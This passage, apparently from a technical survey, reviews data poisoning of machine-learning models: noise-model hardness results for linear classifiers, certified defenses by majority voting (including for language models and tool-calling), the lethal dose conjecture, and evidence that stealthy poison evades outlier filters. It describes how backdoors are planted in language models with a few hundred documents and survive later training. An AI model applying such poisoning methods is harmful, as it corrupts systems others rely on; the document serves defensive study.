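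A language-model developer is closer to the case of a single distribution, since nobody requires the model to learn well from every conceivable mix of text. Ordinary training also doesn't ignore contradictions. A model trained on both "yes" and "no" as answers to a question becomes less certain of either, so the factor of two doesn't apply directly. But the enormous gap was shown for an artificial problem, and in February 2026 Blanc and colleagues left the search for natural conditions that limit the gap to future work. Vallinayagam and colleagues cite a more natural example from outside classification, a 2017 result on estimating the average of Gaussian data, where broad families of efficient methods need far more data against replacement than against addition.

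Nasty noise also undermines a common way to make training more reliable, which is to train several models on separate parts of the data and keep the one that does best on held-out examples. The adversary sees the training and held-out examples together, so it can coordinate its changes to both. Blanc and colleagues proved that this train-and-select procedure can fail and gave a replacement that works but needs polynomially more data and time.

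### Linear classifiers

Theorists know most about how a stronger adversary affects computing time for linear classifiers, which they call halfspaces. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A simple spam filter might have a weight for each word. With clean data, a standard method called linear programming finds good weights quickly.

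The table gives the error that a learner can guarantee under three noise models when 1% of the labels are wrong, ignoring a small allowance that shrinks with more data. The guarantees hold for any distribution of inputs. Error here means disagreement with the noisy labels, so even the true rule has an error of 1%.

| Noise model | Unlimited computing time | Efficient learner |
|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise at 1% | 1% | 1% |
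| Massart noise, at most 10% on any input | 1% | 10% |
| Agnostic noise | 1% | About 50% |

In all of these cases, a polynomial number of examples contains enough information to get close to 1%, but the right weights are hard to find. A flat boundary through the origin can divide 1,000 points in 50 dimensions in about 10⁸⁴ ways, which is too many to try.

Random classification noise is manageable because it weakens the relationship between features and labels equally everywhere, so the learner can correct for it. Under Massart noise, some inputs may have clean labels while others are mislabeled 10% of the time, and the learner doesn't know which. Until 2019, no known efficient method guaranteed an error below even 49% with 1% Massart noise.

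*Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gives a method whose error comes as close as desired to η, the highest noise rate on any input. The method first fits a linear classifier with a loss that penalizes mistakes more the farther they are from the boundary. This classifier may be poor overall, but the paper proves that it is accurate for some group of inputs far from the boundary. The method keeps the classifier's answers for that group and repeats the process on the remaining inputs.

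An error of η can still be much higher than the average noise. If labelers are wrong 10% of the time on a few hard items and almost never on the others, the average noise might be 1% while the guarantee stays at 10%. In *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022) showed that no efficient learner can guarantee an error below a constant multiple of η, even when the average noise is tiny. Their result assumes that a problem called Learning With Errors (LWE) is as hard as cryptographers believe.

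Learning with errors (LWE) is the problem of distinguishing a list of slightly inaccurate equations with a secret solution from a list of random numbers. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues showed how to convert either list into labeled examples. The equations become a linear classification problem with a little Massart noise, and the random numbers become examples with practically random labels. A learner that beat the limit would do well on the first set of examples and badly on the second, so it could be used to solve LWE.

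Agnostic noise is harder still, because an efficient learner can't be sure of doing noticeably better than a coin toss. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues credit this result to 2006 papers by Guruswami and Raghavendra and by Feldman and colleagues, and to a 2016 paper by Daniely. Daniely's result holds even when some linear classifier fits almost all the labels, but it assumes that a different problem, about random logical formulas, is hard.

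On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack, found by its model Claude, on problems related to LWE. KIberblick's *KI und Kryptografie* (2026) explains that the attack exploits the extra algebraic structure of variants such as Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that a review panel found no new attack for conventional computers and no quantum improvement against less structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind these problems. The results on linear classifiers rely on plain LWE, which lacks the extra structure, so they still hold.

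### Ways around the hardness

A defender can reduce the computation needed by assuming more about the clean data. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) reports that efficient learners can get close to the lowest possible error under Massart noise if the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. With agnostic noise and Gaussian inputs, efficient learners can get within a constant factor of the best error. They can also get within a fixed gap of it, but the running time rises steeply as the gap gets smaller. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) proves, again assuming that LWE is hard, that no efficient learner can reach a gap that shrinks slightly faster than 1/√(ln *d*), where *d* is the number of features. This holds even for boundaries that pass through the origin.

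*Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) gives an idea of how much computation a stronger adversary demands. Theorists believe that getting within *ε* of the best error takes a number of steps that grows at least as fast as the number of features to the power 1/*ε*², up to a constant in the exponent. With 100 features and an *ε* of 10 percentage points, that would be 10²⁰⁰ steps if the constant were 1. Real text isn't Gaussian, so a developer couldn't count on even this more modest guarantee.

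If poison is rare enough, a defender may be able to avoid it by training on a random sample of the data. A linear classifier with 1,000 features needs roughly 100,000 examples to reach an error of 1%. If one example in ten million is poisoned, a random sample of that size has only a 1% chance of containing any poison, so the defender can treat it as clean.

With more computing time, this idea works at higher noise rates. Blanc and colleagues cite a result by Kearns and Li that any efficient learner needing *m* clean examples can be adapted to tolerate malicious noise at a rate of about (ln *m*)/*m*. At that rate, a random sample of *m* examples has about a 1 in *m* chance of being clean, so a defender who trains a model on each of about *m* samples and tests them all can expect to find a good one. This could be practical for a small classifier that filters data, but not for a large language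 model, which needs most of the available data and is expensive to train even once.

### What carries over to neural networks

The hardness results of Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues rule out every efficient learner, whatever kind of classifier it produces, including a neural network trained by gradient descent for a reasonable length of time. But they only show that some datasets would defeat such a learner. The datasets in the proofs come from cryptographic problems, and there is no particular reason to expect real text to resemble them. A network may do much better in practice than the worst case allows, although nobody can guarantee this in general.

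The positive results carry over less well. Developers don't train networks with the 2019 method for Massart noise. They usually fit linear classifiers by minimizing a single convex loss, which has no false minimum to get stuck in. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos proved that this works under random classification noise if the inputs keep some distance from the boundary. Under Massart noise, for every convex loss, there are cases where the result is no better than guessing. This limit applies directly to simple linear filters. A neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights, so the theorem doesn't show whether networks would succeed or fail.

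Gradient descent has more in common with statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only to estimate averages, because each of its steps uses an average over a batch of examples. Blanc, Lange and colleagues proved that statistical-query algorithms behave about the same against adaptive and oblivious adversaries, without any random selection. The theorem needs accurate averages, and small batches give rough ones, so it only suggests that seeing the data gives an attacker little advantage against a network. The network could still be vulnerable to both kinds of attacker. All the learning guarantees above limit average error, so a learner that achieved them could still contain a backdoor.

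The comparison between noise models can still help a developer decide how to collect data. For instance, assigning items to labelers at random turns a dishonest labeler's agnostic noise into something close to Massart noise. If that labeler handles 1% of the items, the 2019 method then guarantees an efficient linear learner an error of about 1%. Without random assignment, an efficient linear learner has no useful guarantee, and no practical amount of computation is known to provide the same one after the data has been collected.

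## What worst-case guarantees cost in accuracy and certified budget

A certificate covers one output at a time, whether or not the input contains a trigger, so it rules out backdoors that a limit on average error could allow. It assumes almost nothing about the attacker except the poisoning budget. In exchange, the developer accepts lower accuracy, more computing time or both, and the guarantee often covers only a handful of changes to the training data.

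### Certifying an answer by majority vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) showed how to get such certificates from neural networks. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and returns the answer that gets the most votes.

The developer assigns each example to a part using a hash function, which turns the example's content into a number. Because that number depends only on the example itself, adding or deleting one example doesn't move any others. If the developer instead split the data in order into blocks of a thousand, inserting one example at the start would push another across every boundary. Training also has to be repeatable, so the developer sorts each part and fixes the random seed.

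Each added or deleted example then affects only one model. The proof assumes the worst, which is that the attacker now controls that model's vote completely. The most damaging thing to do with it is to take a vote from the leading answer and give it to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. If the leader has *V*₁ votes and the runner-up has *V*₂, the lead after *k* changes is at least

*V*₁ − *V*₂ − 2*k*

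The leader still wins if this is 1 or more, so an answer survives *k* changes if

*V*₁ − *V*₂ ≥ 2*k* + 1

Suppose 50 models vote 40 to 10. The lead is 30, and the largest *k* that satisfies the rule is 14. After 14 changes, the worst possible result is 26 to 24. A fifteenth change could produce a tie at 25, and the answer would stay the same only if the developer's tie-breaking rule favored it.

Rewriting an example counts as two changes because it removes the old version from one part of the training data and may add the new version to another. A certificate for 14 changes therefore covers 14 planted documents but only seven rewritten ones.

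The developer can compute a certificate even if the training data is already poisoned. If the dataset contains up to 14 changes, a vote of 40 to 10 proves that the clean dataset would have produced the same answer. But to catch a backdoor this way, the developer has to count the votes on an input that contains the trigger, because certificates for test questions without the trigger give no information about it.

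### What a certificate against 250 documents would take

Souly and colleagues planted their backdoor with 250 documents. Certifying an answer against that many requires a lead of 501 votes, so the developer needs at least 501 models even if they all agree. Dividing a corpus of 260 billion tokens among 501 models gives each about 519 million. At the 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used, that is the right amount of data for a model with about 26 million parameters, while the whole corpus would support one with 13 billion.

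Training all these models would take about 1/501 of the computation that the single large model takes, because each would have 1/501 of the parameters and see 1/501 of the data. But quality would be lower. Voting can't restore everything that small models lack, because a fact that appears in only 200 documents can reach at most 200 of the 501 models, which is fewer than half.

A developer could manage with 501 models only if they all chose the same next word, which rarely happens on ordinary text. If 60% chose one word and 20% chose another, the lead would be 40% of the votes, and the developer would need 1,253 models. Each model would then have enough data for only about 10 million parameters.

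This arithmetic applies only to one method, which assumes that a single bad document gives the attacker full control of a model, so it doesn't show that a large corpus is impossible to defend. A hash function would scatter 250 documents over roughly 200 of the 501 models, and most of those would receive just one. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, even 100 documents in one model were too few. If each small model also needed 250, an attacker whose documents spread evenly would have to plant about 125,000. With partitioning, the attacker would then again need something like a fixed fraction of the data rather than a fixed number of documents. It is unknown whether models this small need as many documents, since the smallest that Souly and colleagues tested had 600 million parameters.

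### Accuracy and running costs on images

Levine and Feizi's results varied widely between tasks. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, they trained 3,000 models on about 20 images each and had the models vote on each answer. This certified at least half of the test images against 509 changes to the training data. A typical model was right only half the time, but the vote was right 93.4% of the time.

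On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object, a vote among 50 models was 70.2% accurate, and half of the test images could be certified against only nine changes to the training data. With 250 models, the certified budget fell to five and accuracy to 55.7%. With 1,000, the vote was wrong on more than half of the images. More models allow a larger lead in the vote in principle, but each one trains on less data, and badly trained models don't all predict the right answer.

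Assuming a weaker attacker, who can change labels but not images, gave far better results on the same photographs. Each model can then learn what objects look like from all the images, and needs only the labels from its own part of the data. With 1,000 models, this version certified half of the test images against 392 changed labels and was 89.0% accurate. The two versions used different networks, which may explain some of the gap, but the comparison still suggests that assuming a strong attacker can greatly reduce accuracy and certified budget. A developer who writes questions in-house and sends them out for labeling could justify the weaker assumption, but one who scrapes questions and answers together from the web could not.

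Later improvements to the voting method brought modest gains. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, split the data more finely and gave each piece to several models in overlapping combinations. A poisoned example then affects several models, but some of them may not have voted for the leading answer anyway, so the worst case is less severe. On CIFAR-10, the share of test images they could certify against ten changes to the training data rose from 46.4% with 50 models to 50.3% with 1,600. The largest gain on any of their three datasets was 4.8 percentage points.

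Wang and Feizi (2023) ran a harder test in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, using a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. The certified budgets in the table are calculated from the voting rule, assuming a unanimous vote. The other figures were measured on a single graphics processor.

| Models | Accuracy | Largest possible certified budget | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images |
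|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 0 | 5.3 hours | 14.8 seconds |
| 3 | 35.9% | 1 | 3.7 hours | 28.9 seconds |
| 7 | 26.0% | 3 | 3.0 hours | 47.2 seconds |
| 16 | 18.3% | 7 | 2.9 hours | 119.4 seconds |

Using three models instead of one reduced accuracy by almost a third and protected against at most one bad image in 1.28 million. Training took less time because Wang and Feizi used narrower networks when they trained more of them, but classification took longer because every network has to process every image.

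Accuracy fell mostly because each network had less training data, rather than because the networks were narrower. In an experiment that split the data into four parts, a network of the same reduced width scored 50.7% when it trained on all the images and 24.0% when it trained on a quarter of them. Voting raised the 24.0% to 32.1%. Accuracy fell less on an easier task, in which Wang and Feizi counted a prediction as correct if the true category was among the model's top 100. It went from 97.0% with one model to 83.2% with 16.

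In practice, voting also gave some protection beyond the certified budget. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor by adding a black square to 32 training images and changing their labels. That is more than four times the number of changes that 16 votes can certify, yet the backdoor worked on 22.5% of test images against 16 models, compared with 70.3% against a single model. With 384 poisoned images, the benefit had practically disappeared.

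Wang and Feizi point out that if an attack depended only on the percentage of poison, splitting the data wouldn't help, because each part would contain about the same percentage as the whole. Voting helps when a model needs a certain number of poisoned examples to learn the backdoor. There is evidence that backdoors in language models need a roughly fixed number, so a developer has some reason to expect partitioning to withstand more poison than the certificate guarantees.

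### Certificates for language models

Text is harder to certify than an image label. A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so an attacker who changes one early word may change everything that follows. Ghitu and Wicker therefore have all the models vote on each token before any of them continues. A passage's certificate is the smallest certificate among its tokens.

Here, stability means a guarantee that the output can't change at all, and validity means a guarantee that it can't become a particular harmful output. Stability is often stricter than a developer needs, since there are many harmless ways to begin an answer.

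Suppose 20 of 50 models choose "You" as the first word, 18 choose "To", and the other 12 choose other harmless words. The lead is only two votes, so the stability certificate is zero, meaning the word isn't guaranteed to stay the same after even one changed vote. But to make a harmful word with no votes win, an attacker must take votes from both leaders. After 12 changes the harmful word has at most 12 votes, while "You" and "To" still have at least 26 between them, so one of them has at least 13. The first word is therefore valid against 12 changes. But the developer has to specify the harmful outputs in advance, and the validity certificate doesn't cover any that were left out.

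Ghitu and Wicker got their best results on tool-calling, where a model decides which external program to run. They split 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each part. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the dataset, to make the system choose a different tool, which is about the most that a vote among 500 models can certify.

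The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker give no figure for one model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so we can't tell from their results how much accuracy was lost by partitioning the data. A large certificate also doesn't mean that the choice is correct, because a mistake shared by all 500 models would still get one.

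This probably worked much better than on ImageNet because the models had already learned language in pretraining and needed only 100 examples of the task. But the certificate covers only the fine-tuning data. If someone had poisoned the pretraining data, all 500 copies would have started with the same backdoor and could all have voted for the attacker's chosen output.

Each answer also required evaluating 500 models, which took 150 seconds when they ran one after another on a single graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would bring the delay back down but would still require 500 evaluations. Ghitu and Wicker cut the time about sixfold by fine-tuning only the last three layers of each model, so that the models could share the rest. The median certificate then fell to 163 examples and accuracy to 54%.

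Guarantees for free-form answers were much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker split a public set of human preferences about chatbot responses into 20 parts and trained three kinds of model on them. With 20 votes, a guarantee can cover at most nine changes. The paper doesn't state how many preference pairs the set contained, so that budget can't be converted to a percentage. With their best voting scheme, the average response was stable against one change for only about eight tokens, and against nine changes for about one token.

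The reported validity rate is over 90% at nine changes, but it covers only the first token of a response. It is also a collective guarantee for a batch of 100 prompts, which assumes that the attacker makes one set of nine changes to affect as many of the prompts as possible. When the attacker can tailor the nine changes to a single prompt, the rate is between 26% and 55%, depending on the model. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a developer worried about one particular question.

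The collective figures warrant some caution. Reasoning about the whole batch improved the rate by at most about nine points for stability, but by 44 to 69 points for validity at nine changes. In the proof, an attacker who controls nine models controls them on every prompt, so a gain that large is surprising. The paper's formula also treats models that don't yet vote for the harmful output as beyond the attacker's reach, which is the opposite of the explanation in the accompanying proof.

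Ghitu and Wicker also tested a real attack, poisoning 10% of the preference data so that models would mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla, when a prompt ended with a particular question. That is far more poisoning than the certificate covers. In the three cases where the attack worked best on a single model, voting cut its success rate from 40–49% to 2–6%, and the rate against a vote never exceeded 6% in 24 comparisons. However, each voting model received only a twentieth as many training steps as the single model. Some of the improvement may have come from this shorter training, which may also have limited what the models learned from the rest of the data.

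Agreement can be misleading for a similar reason. When the models voted on five-token phrases, later phrases often had larger certificates than earlier ones. Ghitu and Wicker found that the models were falling back on stock refusals, which are very robust but not very useful. They suggest that a shortage of data in each part makes this more likely.

### Exact certification

Voting reduces accuracy because no model is trained on all the data. Sosnin and colleagues keep the ordinary training procedure and calculate the most damage an attack could do. They write the attacker's possible changes, every training step and the final test as one optimization problem. A mixed-integer solver, which is a general-purpose optimization program, then searches for the most damaging attack. Each attack it finds sets a lower limit on the worst-case damage. The solver also updates an upper limit as it runs,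 and when the two limits are equal, the worst-case damage is known exactly.

The number of possible attacks grows extremely fast with the number of changed labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and about 17 trillion ways to choose ten. The solver can rule out many of these without trying them, but on a dataset of 100 points, it could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when five or fewer labels were changed. The largest dataset in the study had 320 training examples, and every model was a single linear layer. The result also holds only for one fixed order of the data and one random seed.

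When time runs out, the upper limit is still a valid certificate, though it may be loose. It can still improve on earlier methods that compute only approximate bounds, which could not guarantee a correct prediction on even one test example in any of these experiments. Exact certification is therefore useful for finding where faster methods are too cautious, but it is far from practical for a language model.

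### How much poison any defense can tolerate

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) argue in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that there is little room to certify more than voting already does. They conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner needs *n* clean examples to answer a question reliably, then no defense that trains on *N* examples can tolerate more than about *N*/*n* poisoned ones, ignoring a constant factor. They assume an attacker who knows what clean data looks like and can both add and remove examples.

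The intuition comes from drawing *n* examples at random from a dataset of *N*. If *N*/*n* examples in the dataset are poisoned, the draw will contain one of them on average, so a learner that needs all *n* to be clean can no longer rely on a clean draw.

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 questions about 500 medicines, 200 on each, and that knowing about one medicine doesn't help with any other. A learner has to see about 500 random examples to expect one about a given medicine, so *n* is about 500 and *N*/*n* is about 200. An attacker would have to replace the same number of examples, 200, to remove everything true about that medicine from the data, and no training method could then recover it.

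Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for this kind of memorization, for a simple matching task, and for data that forms round Gaussian clusters. It remains a conjecture in general, but they give a broader reason to believe it. If two possible worlds call for different answers but the examples they produce differ only 1% of the time, a learner needs on the order of 100 examples to tell them apart. An attacker can make one world look exactly like the other by changing about 1% of the data, or 1,000 examples out of 100,000, which is again about *N*/*n*.

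If the conjecture is right, partition aggregation is already close to the best possible defense. A developer can split *N* examples into *N*/*n* parts, where *n* is just enough examples to train a decent model, and the number of changes the vote tolerates is proportional to the number of parts. Improving the guarantee then requires a learner that needs less data. Wang and colleagues tried this by training on altered copies of each picture, a standard technique for small datasets. At similar accuracy, the certified budget roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on a set of traffic signs.

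Pretraining has the same effect on a larger scale, which would explain why 100 examples per model were enough for tool-calling. But *n* depends on the question. A model may need very few new examples to recognize a polite refusal and an enormous number to learn an obscure fact from random web text, so a developer can't expect one certified budget to apply to everything a model does.

### Attackers who only want general damage

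*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that these bounds can greatly overstate what some attackers can do. The conjecture and the voting certificates both assume an attacker who uses the whole budget on one question. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to affect many answers with the same budget. Many such attackers can also only add data, whereas the conjecture assumes they can remove it too. The paper adds that *n* is usually unknown, which makes the conjecture hard to apply.

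On MNIST, a vote among 1,200 models could not certify any test image against 600 poisoned images, or 1% of the training set. Yet the best known attack, using three times as much poison against an ordinary undefended network, reduced accuracy only from over 99% to about 90%.

The comparison exaggerates a real gap. A vote among 1,200 models can rarely certify a prediction against 600 changes, because 600 is half the models, so the 0% mostly reflects the number of models used. The best known attack may also not be the strongest possible one. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the two figures.

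Wang and colleagues measured one source of the pessimism directly in their work on overlapping parts. With 50 models on CIFAR-10, they certified 67.9% of test images against an attacker who can choose a different single change for each image. They guaranteed 68.8% accuracy against an attacker who makes one change for the whole test set. The difference is small, but it could grow with the budget, since an attacker with only one change has little to divide between targets.

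General damage can also be severe. Suya and colleagues tested the strongest known attacks on linear classifiers, adding poison equal to 3% of the training data. Error rose by less than four percentage points when distinguishing handwritten 6s from 9s, but by more than 30 when detecting spam in a collection of Enron emails. They attribute the difference to the data, because linear classifiers resist poison well when the two classes are far apart and tightly clustered, and when the attacker can't insert very extreme examples. A developer who expects only this kind of attacker could therefore reasonably plan for less than the worst case on data like the digits, but not on data like the emails.

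## What goes wrong when corruption is assumed to be random or weak

Worst-case guarantees take a lot of resources, and a developer might reasonably doubt that real attackers come close to the worst case. Researchers have raised this doubt for years, with good evidence.

### The case for a weaker attacker

In early poisoning papers, researchers chose the conditions under which they tested their own attacks. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) reproduced four attacks on image classifiers roughly as published, with success rates between 69% and 92%, then changed the conditions one at a time. When the victim trained on randomly flipped and cropped copies of its images, which is standard practice, one attack's success rate fell from 92% to 51% and another's from 88% to 19%. Three of the four attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time against a model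 whose architecture the attacker didn't know. The attack that began at 92% worked 7% of the time on a mirror image of the target picture.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also built a standard test in which the attacker controls 500 of 50,000 training images. Five of the six attacks they tried succeeded less than 3% of the time, but the sixth succeeded 26% of the time, and they did not conclude that poisoning was harmless.

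Researchers have also assumed unrealistically strong attackers. In federated learning, many phones or organizations train a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting updates to a server. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, pointed out that attack papers assumed an adversary had compromised up to 25% of the participants. That would mean compromising 250 million phones for Google's Gboard keyboard, which has about a billion installations. When 0.1% of participants trained on poisoned data, accuracy on a handwriting task fell only from 83.4% to 81.4%, even without a defense. Limiting how much data each participant could contribute was highly effective and required few resources.

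That study covers only attackers who want to make a model worse at everything, and its results depend heavily on what the attacker can tamper with. An attacker who could change the updates themselves, and not just the data used to compute them, reduced accuracy to 73.4% with a tenth as many participants.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry, 71.6% of whom said that outsiders could not access their training data. By contrast, 13 of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the data, and the other three assumed more. But at least 42% of the respondents who said outsiders had no access took some of their data from public sources, where an attacker could have changed it before the company collected it. *Real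 Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) adds that real attackers use simple tactics, so security teams have not prioritized defenses against more elaborate ones.

Most experiments on large language models came later. He, Xing and colleagues (2025) renewed the objection for these models in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*. They found that most published attacks assume the attacker can insert or modify training data, without showing how. Developers clean web text with several kinds of filter and supervise the people who write and annotate data for later stages. Any poison that gets through must survive further training, which the attacker doesn't control and knows little about.

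This argument has partly held up. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, clean fine-tuning removed most of the shift in a model's preferences, but filters caught poisoned comments hardly more often than ordinary ones. Hu and colleagues have since shown that a backdoor planted in pretraining can survive a full sequence of clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The complaint about budgets has held up worst, because Souly and colleagues needed to poison only 0.00016% of the training data for their largest model, not 10%.

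*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defenses for federated learning and found that many of their tests were too easy. About 30% of the papers used only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is hard to poison with or without a defense, and about 40% used simple attacks such as random noise or flipped labels. The case for assuming a weaker attacker in federated learning still looks strong, because an attack the paper tested on data from about 342,000 users of the programming site Stack Overflow had no effect even on an undefended system. But *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 15 attacks and 17 defenses, explains that while statistical filters stop the simplest attacks well, later attacks evade detection by imitating the normal variation between participants.

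The practicality critique therefore gives a developer good reasons to assume an attacker with a smaller budget, less knowledge or narrower access. It doesn't justify assuming that errors fall at random, because even an attacker who uses simple tactics on a small scale chooses a target.

### Two hundred wrong labels

Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples, 200 of them from one subgroup, such as loan applications from a particular town. If 200 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, the noise rate is 2% whether the errors came from chance or from an attacker.

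As in the medicine example, few random errors would fall in the subgroup, but an attacker could place all 200 there. The probability that random errors would affect even half of the subgroup is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰. The table shows the effect on a model that predicts the majority label among similar examples.

| | Random flips | Chosen flips |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in the subgroup | About 4 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
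| Wrong labels elsewhere | About 196 of 9,800 | None |
| True error on the subgroup | Near 0% | Near 100% |
| True average error | Near 0% | Near 2% |
| Error measured on held-out examples from the same set | Near 2% | Near 0% |

The average obscures the damage, and testing on held-out examples from the same set is even more misleading. After the attack, the held-out labels for the subgroup are wrong too, so the model's predictions match them and it appears perfect. After random flips, the model has learned the right answers, but its predictions differ from the 2% of held-out labels that are wrong. The developer would therefore measure a higher error after the harmless random flips than after the harmful attack.

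The attacker needs only 101 of the 200 flips for wrong labels to outnumber correct ones in the subgroup. Random errors would have to affect about half the dataset, or 5,000 examples, to do the same, which is about 50 times as many.

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) studies a version of this attack in which the adversary adds mislabeled examples from the subgroup instead of changing existing labels. The amount of poison is proportional to the subgroup's size, so it can be a tiny share of the whole dataset. If the subgroup is distinct enough, the model learns the wrong answer for it without changing its answers elsewhere. *Fragile Giants* (2024) places such attacks between those that lower accuracy everywhere and those that target particular examples the attacker already knows.

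A developer with some trustworthy labels could find the damage by measuring the error separately for each subgroup. The equivalent in federated learning is to measure how well the model works for individual participants, but Khan and colleagues found that only 4% of the defense papers they surveyed reported this.

### One defense on three datasets

A defense can also pass a demanding test on one dataset and fail an easier one on another. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studies a simple defense for linear classifiers. The defense finds the center of each class, discards examples too far from their own class's center, and trains on the rest. To give it its best chance, the researchers first let it use the true centers, which a real developer wouldn't know.

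| Task | Training examples | Features | Error without poison | Poison added | Error under the strongest attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling handwritten 1s from 7s | 13,007 | 784 | 1% | 30% | At most 4% |
| Telling pictures of dogs from fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1% | 30% | At most 4% |
| Telling positive from negative reviews (IMDB) | 25,000 | 89,527 | 12% | 3% | 23% |

The attack on the reviews did far more damage with a tenth as much poison. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to differences between the datasets. The two classes of image are well separated, so an example that stays near the center of its own class can't do much harm. The reviews contain tens of thousands of words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, and the centers of the two classes are close together. An attacker therefore has much more room to create harmful examples that the filter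 accepts. Suya and colleagues later reported a similar contrast between handwritten digits and emails.

A developer who tested this defense only on the digits would have trusted it, especially because a 30% budget would have made the test look severe. Testing it on the pictures of dogs and fish as well would have strengthened that false confidence. Test datasets are useful only if they differ from each other in ways that matter to an attacker, such as the number of irrelevant features. The safest choice is to test on the developer's own data or very similar data.

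The damage depended as much on the attack as on the data. Steinhardt and colleagues also tried inserting copies of real examples with the opposite label, and this failed even on the reviews. A developer who simulated an attacker this way would have judged all three datasets safe. Because tests cover only known attacks, Steinhardt and colleagues also calculated upper limits on the damage. For the images, these limits were low, at 7% and 10% error. For text, the limit was far above the error from the best attack they found, so the worst case for the reviews may be higher than 23%.

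The next experiment removed this unrealistic advantage, so the defense had to estimate the centers from the poisoned data. Both image datasets were still safe with up to 5% poison. At 30%, the attacker could move the estimated centers and so change which examples the filter accepted, and error rose to 40% on the digits and 22% on the dogs and fish. A filter that learns what is normal from the training data relies on the poison being too rare to change what it learns.

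### Poison that looks normal

Many defenses assume that harmful examples are outliers. This makes sense for accidental errors, such as a misplaced decimal point, because the most harmful errors tend to be the easiest to spot. But an attacker who expects outliers to be filtered out has good reason to avoid extreme values.

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan or the energy use of household appliances. The attack could be adjusted to trade off damage against being hard to detect. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not which defense the developer chose.

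Three defenses were tested on four real datasets. TRIM repeatedly selects the data that the model fits best and trains only on that. Huber regression keeps all the examples but limits the influence of those with large errors. SEVER removes examples that pull the model in unusual directions. Against the most cautious version of the attack, the model had larger errors with most of the defenses than with none. The defenses could discard genuine examples that lay far from the rest while keeping poisoned ones close to the clean data. The results were similar for neural networks.

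Even against an attacker who made no attempt to hide, some of the defenses helped only when less than about 15% of the data was poisoned, and made the model worse above that. Most defenses of this kind also require the developer to estimate how much of the data is poisoned. A wrong estimate can reduce accuracy even when there is no attack.

The practicality critique applies to this study too. Few attackers can see all the training data, and poisoning budgets above 15% are out of reach in most settings. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues defend the large budgets by pointing to industrial sensors, where one vulnerability in a popular model can let an attacker control many devices with almost no extra effort. That is plausible for a factory but not for web text. An inconspicuous attack also does less damage per example, so a result that is "worse than no defense" can still be a fairly small loss.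 Even so, the study shows that adding an outlier filter can do harm.

BayesClean uses the uncertainty of the model's prediction at each example to decide whether to reject it, and doesn't require knowing what share of the data is poisoned. In the paper that proposed it, BayesClean did better than the other defenses when the attack was inconspicuous and there were many poisoned examples.

Language models have a similar problem. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that poison in fine-tuning data survived all 11 data-level defenses it tested.

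These findings weaken one of the better arguments for optimism, which is that the defender can inspect both the dataset and the trained model after the attacker has chosen the poisoned examples, as Souly and colleagues note. This helps only if the defender can recognize the poison or its effects. An attacker can guess that the defender will look for outliers, low-quality text or a drop in average accuracy, and can choose examples that avoid all three.

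### When a benign model is reasonable

Assuming benign noise is still right when the errors are accidental, the developer has measured them, and they don't depend on what the example is about. A company that digitizes its own paper records might meet these conditions if its clerks make typing mistakes at a steady rate and have nothing to gain from any particular mistake.

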